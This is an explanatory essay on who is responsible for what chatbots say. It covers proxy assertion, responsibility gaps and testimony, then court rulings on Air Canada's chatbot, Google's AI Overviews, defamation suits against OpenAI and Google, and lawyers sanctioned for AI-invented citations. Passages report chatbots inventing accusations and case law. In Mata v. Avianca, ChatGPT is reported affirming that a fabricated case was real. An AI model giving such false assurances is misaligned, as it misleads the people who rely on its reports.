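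Arora offers another version of the view, in which machines can make proxy assertions for their designers, their deployers or both. Arora argues against theories that classify an utterance by what it does for its audience. Freiman and Miller (2020), for example, ask in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker. Arora answers that the computer's announcement needs somebody on whose behalf it is made. Williams and Bayne point out that, on this account, talking clocks and thermometers also make proxy assertions. The account therefore requires very little of the proxy and depends almost entirely on who the principal is.

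### What makes someone the principal?

In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig discusses a 2017 statement in which Barack Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, denied that Obama or any White House official under him had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. This counted as Obama's denial because he had authorised Lewis to speak for him and the audience knew that Lewis had this role. It would have counted even if Obama had been asleep when Lewis spoke. Spokespeople do not have to believe what they say, and if the statement is a lie, the person they speak for is the one lying.

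The pharmacy chain seems to meet both conditions. It put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, and customers generally understand that a company speaks to them through its website. It doesn't matter that nobody at the chain had seen the sentence about twelve tablets, since press officers also answer unexpected questions in their own words. But Ludwig adds that a principal who gives only general directions cannot have intended each particular sentence, and that reporters usually attribute such answers to the spokesperson. So authorisation can make the chain answerable for the dose without showing that the chain meant to say it.

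Endorsing a proxy means approving what it says, which is separate from authorising it to speak. Williams and Bayne interpret the RobotCop case as one of "blanket endorsement", in which the police department approves in advance whatever the system outputs. A company might authorise a chatbot but refuse to endorse what it says, for instance by printing "Our assistant can make mistakes" under the text box. But if Bart sends Lisa out with his money, he cannot disown the purchase just because he never approved the brand. Similarly, a company that invites questions about medicines should not be able to disown all the answers with one line of small print, though a clear and specific warning might limit what customers can expect.

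People can also adopt an output as their own claim afterwards. If one of the chain's pharmacists reads the chatbot's reply and copies it into a leaflet, she makes the claim herself, and the chatbot has only supplied a draft.

### Missing principals and puzzling proxies

Suppose the customer had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead. Williams and Bayne object that such conversations usually have no clear principal. Somebody chose the words of the recording "Please mind the gap", and a phone that reads out a text message from your brother passes on his words. A chatbot's reply is different because an algorithm generates it with no direct human involvement, a point for which they cite Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024).

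None of the obvious candidates fits well. The developer offers the chatbot for poems, tax questions and much else, so it is hard to believe that the developer endorses every sentence. The customer wrote the prompt, but she was looking for an answer and can hardly be asserting it to herself. The claim might instead belong to the people who wrote the training texts, since Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, holds that whatever communicative competence chatbots have derives from claims in those texts. But those people did not authorise anyone to speak for them.

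The proxy view explains only chatbots that an organisation uses to speak for it. Williams and Bayne think this greatly reduces the view's appeal, because general-purpose chatbots are the ones that made it tempting to think of machines as speakers. A defender can reply that the view should be limited in this way, because most of what a general-purpose chatbot outputs may not be anybody's claim.

Butlin and Viebahn raise a difficulty that applies even to the pharmacy. Some proxies read out a script, so they are conduits for somebody else's assertion. Others are free to interpret the principal's views, so they make their own assertions about what the principal believes, and people can criticise them for getting it wrong. The chatbot does not fit easily into either group. If it is a conduit, somebody at the chain should have supplied the message, but nobody there thought that twelve tablets were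 safe. If it is an interpreter, it needs the understanding, beliefs and openness to sanction that critics say chatbots lack.

Green and Michel can answer part of this, because they require the proxy to have only objectives, not conscious intentions. But whether a chatbot has objectives is also disputed. Ludwig makes their position harder to defend, because he holds that even a spokesperson with a script is sincere only if she believes she is saying what her principal wants.

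The difficulty is more serious for theories of what the chatbot is doing than for deciding who is answerable. If a municipality's camera system sends a fine to the wrong driver, the municipality owes that driver a correction, even though the system may not have asserted anything. The pharmacy chain could be answerable on the same basis. But this solution does not explain why talking to a chatbot seems so different from receiving a printed notice.

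### The responsibility gap

It may seem unfair to make a company answer for a sentence it could neither predict nor control. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, in which someone should be held responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. His best-known example is an office-tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer sold it, so the manufacturer could not have foreseen or prevented the delay.

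A gap of this kind means that nobody is responsible, not that someone is responsible and we don't know who. Legislators can fill the gap by passing a law that makes somebody responsible, but doing so only confirms that the gap existed.

Daniel Tigard, and separately Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, doubt that the standard examples are responsibility gaps. The lift did what its maker advertised, and perhaps the executive was just unlucky. Another standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018. Many philosophers thought that nobody could properly answer for her death, but that looks less clear now that the human driver has pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

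Matthias concedes that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The same reasoning applies to most of the pharmacy case. The chain could not have predicted this particular reply, but anyone who puts a language model on a pharmacy's website can predict that it will sometimes get a dose wrong. The chain could have blocked questions about doses or tested the answers. Someone who could foresee a type of error and guard against it has enough control to deserve blame for it.

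### Duties owed to one person

Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create a special gap that would remain even if the lift and the car were mere accidents. The gap arises because speech creates directed duties, which are owed to particular people. A drunk driver who hits somebody has to answer to the whole community. But if you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to that friend to be right and to have a good reason for saying so, and you normally owe strangers nothing. You have this duty even if no harm results.

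Löhr imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after Amazon has sold it. The manual warns that it will take about a year to adapt to its owner. Löhr accepts the proxy view for purchases. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, because her contract is with Amazon. But suppose Alexa tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning, but they cannot say why it failed. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to resent them or the company. Yet Alexa has told the owner something false or broken a promise to her, and somebody seems to owe her an answer.

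We can call what happened with the lift an accident because we can describe it without mentioning anyone's duties. Löhr thinks we can't do that with Alexa, because we can only say that it *told* or *promised* her something, and those words imply that a speaker took on a commitment.

This leads Löhr to a dilemma. Either the machine does not speak, in which case people are badly mistaken about what they hear and "we completely lack the language to describe what the chatbot does," or we must widen the concept of responsibility so that a chatbot can have duties to its user. He finds the wider concept more attractive.

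The chocolate order weakens his case because it shows that an organisation can owe a directed duty. Ludwig explains how this is possible even if organisations have no minds. The members of a chess club choose a spokesperson, who announces a tournament with prize money. Her announcement commits the club to holding the tournament and awarding the prize, and players who enter can hold the club to that commitment. A club that decides by majority vote can even be committed to a position that none of its members holds. In the same way, the pharmacy chain can owe an explanation to its customer in particular, because she asked for it.

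The weather and oven examples depend heavily on the manual. Amazon told buyers not to expect reliable answers for a year, and such a warning lowers what they are entitled to expect, much as "I'm only guessing" does in conversation. If Amazon gave no assurance about the weather, there may be no duty at all, rather than a duty that nobody bears. It also matters little that Amazon can't discover why Alexa failed. An employer may owe a customer an apology for what a pharmacist told him last year, even if she has since left and nobody can find out why she said it.

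Löhr is more persuasive about a companion or a general-purpose chatbot, whose user may never think of the company as talking to her. But even if such a chatbot doesn't speak, we can describe what it does. Green and Michel call it *verbal signalling*, and on their account a system designed to convey the information in its sentences signals that information whenever it outputs one. They compare it to a tree frog whose bright skin signals that it is poisonous. A mutant frog with the colours but no poison gives a false signal, but it isn't answerable for it. We could likewise say that the chatbot falsely signalled that twelve tablets were safe. Anyone who finds this description too weak could use Williams and Bayne's term "proto-assertion" instead.

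Widening the concept of responsibility would do little for the customer. If she demanded an explanation and a retraction, the chatbot would probably produce both, but it could not compensate her for the weeks in hospital or correct the website. Löhr thinks companies still answer for defective products and racist outputs. In practice, though, a company might welcome being able to direct complaints to the chatbot instead.

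### Who will stand behind the output?

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that responsibility matters when someone decides what to believe, not only after a mistake. Following Brandom, they hold that whoever asserts something takes responsibility for justifying it. They also hold that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything, and conclude that machines cannot testify. Unless a human being vouches for a machine's outputs, they argue, those outputs are "evidentially worthless" and give nobody a reason for belief.

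Their own reason for denying that machines are responsible is unusual. They argue that responsibility involves remorse and punishment, and that we recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies. It is unclear what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They add that their main argument works for anyone who denies that machines are morally responsible, whatever the reason.

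They illustrate the argument with Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "Rawk! That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not described anything, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

The parrot also shows that "worthless" is too strong. If it is right 99 times out of 100, its squawk is good evidence whether or not anyone vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady partly allow for this. They accept that a person can watch a machine over time and form beliefs from its outputs, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so, though she still doesn't have anyone's word for them. The pharmacy's customer had never tested the chatbot and trusted it because of the name on the website. This fits their explanation that people overlook the testimony gap because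 somebody has almost always vouched for the machine already.

To be fit to vouch for a machine, a person must in most cases have some way of telling whether it works properly, and her community must recognise her judgement, perhaps because she has a good record or belongs to a professional body. She need not be able to explain the machine's inner workings. A chief pharmacist who had checked the chatbot's answers against approved doses might qualify, but the manager who bought it to save money would not. If a customer challenged the pharmacist, she could cite the chatbot's output as an excuse but not as a justification.

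Sparrow and Flenady also warn against naming someone responsible just to have a name. The chain could declare a junior pharmacist responsible for thousands of replies she never sees, but blaming her for claims she could not check would be unjust. They think the testimony gap can only be "plastered over", because a community may always discover that it was wrong to accept somebody's assurance.

### Different people for the same mistake

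The views direct the customer to different people, and some of them give a different answer if she asked a general-purpose chatbot.

| View | Who answers for the reply on the pharmacy's website | Who answers for the same reply from a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | The chain, if law or convention assigns it responsibility | The company offering the chatbot, on the same condition; otherwise nobody |
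| Green and Michel | The chain, if doses are within the chatbot's remit | Nobody, unless the chatbot is acting for someone with commitments about doses |
| Arora | The chain, the AI company or both | The AI company, if anyone |
| Löhr | Probably the chain, since this chatbot is not still learning from its user | The chatbot itself, under a wider concept of responsibility |
| Sparrow and Flenady | Whoever vouched for the chatbot, such as the chief pharmacist | Whoever vouched for it; if nobody did, the customer answers for her own belief |

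The difference matters again when the customer tells her father that twelve tablets are safe and he asks how she knows. If the chain made the claim, she can refer him to the chain, as she could to a human pharmacist, but if nobody made it, she has no one to refer him to.

Authorisation gives the most convincing answer in the pharmacy case. It attributes the claim to the chain, which chose to deploy the chatbot and could have checked it, without relying on any disputed view of what goes on inside a model. It helps much less with a general-purpose chatbot, where it may be better to conclude that nobody made the claim, even if a company is still accountable for the product.

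A company can deny that it authorised a particular statement. Nickel imagines an airline whose automatic ticket agent sells seats at the old price after fares have gone up. The airline says that these agreements did not reflect its intentions and are not binding. In effect, it is saying that nobody is responsible for what its system told customers. Nickel expects judges to settle such disputes, at least in part, by deciding on whose behalf a computer speaks. He adds that their decisions will affect how seriously people take what computers tell them.

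## When must a company answer for what its chatbot says?

Eleven years after Nickel imagined his airline, a Canadian tribunal ruled against a real airline in a very similar case, without considering whether a chatbot can assert anything. Judges in Germany and the United States have since dealt with false statements about people and companies, and they have not considered that question either. They ask who controlled the system, who was harmed by its output and, when the claimant wants money, whether anybody at the company was at fault.

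### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way.

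Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, treated the dispute as one about *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement that somebody relies on to their cost. A claimant has to prove five things, and the tribunal found all of them:

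- Duty of care: Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- An untrue or misleading statement: the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy.
- Negligence: Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Reasonable reliance: Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
- Damage: Moffatt paid full fare for a last-minute trip and would not have taken it on those terms.

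Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." This was his interpretation, and nothing in the decision shows that Air Canada used the phrase. He called the argument remarkable and replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for all the information there, whether from a chatbot or a fixed page. The argument would have been weak even if an employee had given the answer, since employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

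The airline's other defences also failed. It pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also cited its contract terms but never produced them.

Moffatt had asked for $880. Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the same tickets would have cost with a $380 base fare, including taxes and fees. Two arithmetic errors made that amount $20 too low. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The award put Moffatt in nearly the position the chatbot had described, much as if Air Canada had to honour an offer.

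Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, but it carries little weight as precedent. As Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. On a mailing list for private-law scholars, Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a superficial analysis of the problem. Low (2024) replied that the main point must still be correct, because a company that uses any technology to make statements to customers should expect to be liable when those statements are wrong.

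The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the decision. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, regrets on his blog that the tribunal heard nothing about how the chatbot worked. Air Canada could have described the chatbot's training and testing and argued that the company had been careful despite the mistake. Sookman also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the decision applies to language models only by analogy.

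The principle behind it is much older. In a 1972 US case that Sookman discusses, a court held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. This reasoning fits language models badly, since nobody directed the pharmacy's chatbot to output "twelve". A better reason for the same result is that the company chose the tool, benefits from it, and can test it or switch it off.

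### Whose words are they?

Moffatt read the false statement and lost money because of it. In other cases, the output harms the person or company it describes, not the reader. In January 2026 two related Munich publishers found that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, linked them to fraud. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for their online shop, Verlagshaus24. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices. It then listed the supposed tricks, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another company.

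The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

The publishers took Google to the Munich Regional Court. On 28 May, the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach (LG München I, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

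Google had argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German courts do not expect search engines to check every page they list, because the internet would be unusable without search engines and they have no contact with the pages' authors. A search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. EU law similarly protects companies that host other people's content.

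The Munich court held that neither protection applied, because the overviews were Google's own content. They answered the question in new words and arranged the material under headings that no source had used. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other company. Google could have compared each overview with its sources, and people can search the internet well without overviews.

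The court also considered what would happen to the publishers if Google were right. They could not sue the websites, which had never made these claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a falsehood that took some investigation to expose. Philosophers who accept responsibility gaps might say that nobody is responsible when a machine produces a sentence that nobody wrote. The court instead attributed the sentence to the company that had introduced the system and that alone could influence its algorithms. This resembles proxy assertion, but it rests on control of the system rather than permission to speak.

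It is less clear how far this reasoning extends. Some of the accusations, such as the claim that the publishers ignored letters, may have come from customer reviews. The court treated these as Google's own statements too, because the overview had put them in new words. On that view, even a faithful summary of a false article could count as Google's statement. A newspaper that repeats a rumour in its own words faces much the same risk, but an editor has usually decided to print it.

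The court also classed some of the claims as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, partly because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not express anyone's conviction. The statements therefore counted as Google's even though nobody there had to hold the views they expressed. This is no more contradictory than Ludwig's chess club committing itself to a position that none of its members holds.

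Google won in part. When a claim could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that it was probably true, and a few reviews by unknown customers were not enough. The claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection firm was not damaging in this way, so the publishers had to show that it was false. They did not, and the court refused to prohibit the claim.

The publishers wanted an injunction to stop the claims, and German law allows one without proof of fault. By the time of the ruling, Google's overviews had changed, and one warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that its system would produce the old text again. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a register of technology rules, lists the injunction as in force. The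 injunction is only interim, and Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

American platforms have stronger legal protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on a forum, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum. The immunity does not cover content that the service helped to create, which seems to include accusations invented by a chatbot. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

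A company could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote and responds to what the user typed. This argument is somewhat persuasive when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but weak when no page contains the accusation, as with the invented connection in Munich. Judges decided the two main American chatbot defamation cases on other grounds, so those rulings do not settle the question.

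### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

*Defamation* is a false statement to other people that harms someone's reputation. In the United States, a private person who sues for it must usually show that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure must show *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not require ill will. Lawyers who sue a newspaper can ask what the reporter and the editor knew, but a chatbot's output "feels authored, although no human wrote it," as Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) puts it.

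Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over a single exchange between ChatGPT and the journalist Frederick Riehl in May 2023. Riehl had asked about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when Riehl pasted in parts of it. When he gave it a link, it replied that it could not open documents on the internet. He kept trying, and it then described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had connections with the foundation and already had the real complaint. He found within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it, as the ABA Journal reports.

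On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient alone. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he needed to prove as a public figure. He had also admitted that the output did not harm him.

On negligence, Walters argued that OpenAI should not have released a chatbot that it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, a rule known as *strict liability*. Negligence depends on what a reasonable publisher would have done, and Walters offered no evidence about that. He also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

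The tribunal in Moffatt had inferred carelessness from little more than a wrong answer, which Cason refused to do. The two decisions can still be reconciled, because in each the side that brought no evidence about the company's precautions lost. But a standard based on industry practice favours the largest companies. Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which a court would judge it. He also thinks the case was too weak for us to learn much from it, since Walters had suffered no damage.

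Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has stronger facts if he can prove them. His complaint against Google lists 22 statements that its AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. It said in 2025 that the suit mostly concerned errors by Bard, its earlier chatbot, which it had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, but the dates on Starbuck's list do not fit that answer well.

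Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, in a public post that tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later, she wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. He wrote to Google in July and August 2025, and its legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to allege damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It did not rely on Section 230, and for this motion it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory.

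At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck can now proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, but he has not shown that Google is liable. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* records that OpenAI also failed to get Walters's suit dismissed. OpenAI won that case after discovery.

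To win, Starbuck must show by clear and convincing evidence that the knowledge can be "brought home" to the people at Google who were responsible for the publication. Under this rule about organisations, showing that "Google" knew something is not enough. Nobody at Google chose to publish any of the 22 statements, so it is not obvious who those people are. Adams thought they might include the legal department, since managing an AI tool is a team effort, but she left the question until after discovery.

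The letters look like the most promising evidence. A company can know that its chatbot sometimes makes mistakes without knowing that a particular sentence is false. Once the victim points out the falsehood, somebody at the company may know about it, and failing to act begins to look reckless. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, so he could not argue this.

But a letter about one falsehood does not show that the company knew of another. A newspaper that receives a complaint can stop printing the story, whereas a model may produce a new accusation each time. If Starbuck's letters mentioned the claim about the Capitol but not the one about the shooting, Google could have known that the first was false without having heard of the second. Starbuck might reply that after so many false claims about him, Google was reckless to keep answering questions about him at all. This seems fair if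 Google could easily have blocked such answers, which discovery may show.

Starbuck's other evidence is what the chatbot said about itself. According to his complaint, Google's AI stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to treat the AI's statements about him as false but its statements about itself as true. Adams replied that it was at least possible that the tool tracked its users and could examine its own design. She called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before any discovery.

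That is defensible as a ruling on what is possible, but the "admissions" are very weak evidence. Lindsey found that models can report a few of their own internal states, and only unreliably, which is far less than knowing why a developer built a model as it did. A chatbot could give a true count of users only if Google had connected it to records of their conversations. The exact figure doesn't show that Google had done so, since chatbots also invent precise details, as Amanda Guinzburg's did about her essays. Google's engineers and records are much better sources on both points.

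### What a warning changes

OpenAI's warnings supported two of Cason's three grounds. According to a court filing published by Law360, the warning below the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Cason relied on such warnings in holding that a reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact, and again as a sign that OpenAI had been careful.

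Riehl, though, had much more than a general warning. ChatGPT had just output a message that it could not open the link, he knew from experience that it invented things, and he had the actual complaint. It is hard to tell how Cason would have ruled if a reader had seen only the warning below the text box. Goldman remarks that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing these suits.

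Google made a similar argument against Starbuck. Adams declined to consider it yet, because she did not know what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. Delaware law also makes the defence harder, since a claimant need not prove that any reader believed the falsehood. A warning about accidental errors also does not rebut Starbuck's accusation that Google designed its AI to lie about him.

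The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overviews were just as self-contained and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. That reasoning is a problem for any company that advertises a chatbot as a source of answers and then warns people not to believe it.

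These rulings suggest that a warning matters mainly because it affects what a reader can reasonably believe. If the pharmacy's chatbot had given a specific warning, such as "I can't look up doses, so please check the packet," few courts would think the customer could rely on a dose it gave anyway. A general warning under every answer, such as "Our assistant can make mistakes," doesn't help her work out which answer to doubt. It is even less useful to someone in Starbuck's position, who never agreed to the terms and whose neighbours may not have read them.

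### The pharmacy and the AI company

A court that followed Moffatt would probably side with the pharmacy's customer on most points. The chain sells her medicines and invites her questions, so it owes her care, and it knows the right dose or can easily find it. Her reliance on the chatbot is more open to dispute. Rivers did not accept a correct web page as a defence for Air Canada, but here the correct limit was on the packet in the customer's hand, and a judge might reduce her compensation because she did not read it. The chain could also try to show that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly, which Air Canada did not try to do.

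If she had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead, Moffatt's case would help her less, because it concerned a company's answer about its own fares. OpenAI also has customers, but it does not present itself as a pharmacy, and it cannot check answers about every medicine, lawsuit and person in advance. Cason worried that if every error led to liability, nobody could operate a chatbot like ChatGPT. This worry applies less to the pharmacy chain, because it could restrict its chatbot to questions about opening hours.

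Google's overviews fall between these cases because they cover almost any subject, as a general-purpose chatbot does, but each one summarises particular pages. The Munich court's point that Google could compare an overview with those pages does not apply to a chatbot that answers without looking anything up. But the court's concern that victims would be left without a remedy applies even more strongly, because such a chatbot cites no source they could sue.

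None of the four decisions covers what the customer should do if the pharmacy chain and the AI company blame each other. Google and OpenAI each developed and deployed the system at issue, and the tribunal in Moffatt heard nothing about who had built the chatbot. Sookman expects later cases to examine which of the many companies involved in an AI system is responsible for its output. Contracts between the companies may divide the cost, and legislators have proposed rules, but the customer would still have a good reason to start with the chain, because its name was on the website.

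The attorneys general of several US states, including Florida, sued the developer OpenAI in 2026. The courts have not yet decided their claims.

What a company tells the public about its own product is the company's statement, so a state that accuses a developer of misleading the public about its chatbot does not need to show that a sentence the chatbot generated was anyone's claim.

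## When does responsibility fall on the person who uses the output?

People who use a model's output often make claims with it. When the pharmacy's customer tells her father that twelve tablets are safe, she is making the claim herself, and he can fairly ask why she didn't read the packet. Courts have worked out this kind of responsibility most fully for lawyers. Whoever signs a court filing is responsible for all of it, including any part a chatbot wrote.

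### What a signature does

In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which judges often apply to lawyers who cite invented cases, as Hoeflich explains in *AI Sanctions* (2026). A lawyer must sign every filing, and by signing she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. Unlike the pharmacy chain, which could try to authorise a chatbot without endorsing its answers, a lawyer endorses everything in the filing when she signs it. Sparrow and Flenady think every machine output needs a competent person to vouch for it, and Rule 11 gives that role to the lawyer who signs.

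The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, who represented Roberto Mata in an injury suit against the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT to find precedents, and it invented several. When Schwartz asked it whether one of them was real, it replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking it, and both men kept defending the cases after the airline's lawyers had failed to find them. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found bad faith because of "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court," so the penalty was for more than the failure to check. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) mentions a similar ruling from eight days earlier, about a person who had no lawyer.

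Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these rulings. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, but new cases seemed to be slowing. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mainly to better models, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

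The decline may be smaller than it looks. Charlotin may still find more rulings from recent months, and he notes that his database covers only fake citations that a court has dealt with. Mistakes may also have become harder to notice. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who runs a similar Canadian database, told Law Times (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026) that newer models invent more realistic citations and also cite real cases that are irrelevant to the point.

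Vaquill broke down the 1,492 American entries that the database held on 12 October 2026. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and the median among the 158 lawyers' entries that give a sum of money is $3,000. In most of the lawyers' entries, nobody had identified the AI tool. Judges can apply Rule 11 without knowing which tool a lawyer used or whether it can assert anything.

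### Several lawyers, one brief

Responsibility is harder to assign when several people sign the same document. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a ruling of the US District Court for the District of Kansas, concerned patents on changing the appearance of a website's cursor. Overstock had asked the court to exclude the testimony of Lexos's technical expert. Lexos's reply attributed invented quotations to real decisions, cited one decision for nearly the opposite of what it held, and relied on a case called *Hockett v. City of Topeka* that does not exist. The case number given for it belonged to a Social Security appeal heard by Julie Robinson, who was also the judge in the Lexos case.

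Only one of Lexos's lawyers, Sandeep Seth, had used AI, but Robinson held on 2 February that all five who signed had broken Rule 11, and set the penalties according to what each had done. Merken's *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case* reports the total. SC Lawyers Weekly gives Seth's share, and Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* gives the local lawyer's.

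| Lawyer | What he did | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafted the reply with AI and did not check the citations | $5,000 |
| Christopher Joe | Led the case, but never looked at the reply before the team filed it | $6,000 between Joe and Kula |
| Kenneth Kula | Worked on a different reply | $6,000 between Joe and Kula |
| David Cooper | Local lawyer in Kansas; read the draft on the day it was due and checked no citations | $1,000 |
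| Michael Doell | Drafted some sections of a related brief | None |

Cooper's position is the most debatable. He had relied on colleagues who, as far as he knew, had done the research, and nothing in the draft looked odd to him. In ordinary conversation, he could have referred anyone who challenged the claims to those colleagues. But under Rule 11, each person who signs must also be able to answer for the claims. The rule is strict, but a judge could not rely on any of the five signatures if each meant only that the lawyer trusted the other four.

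Judges do not treat every lawyer in Cooper's position alike. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was local counsel like Cooper, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway.

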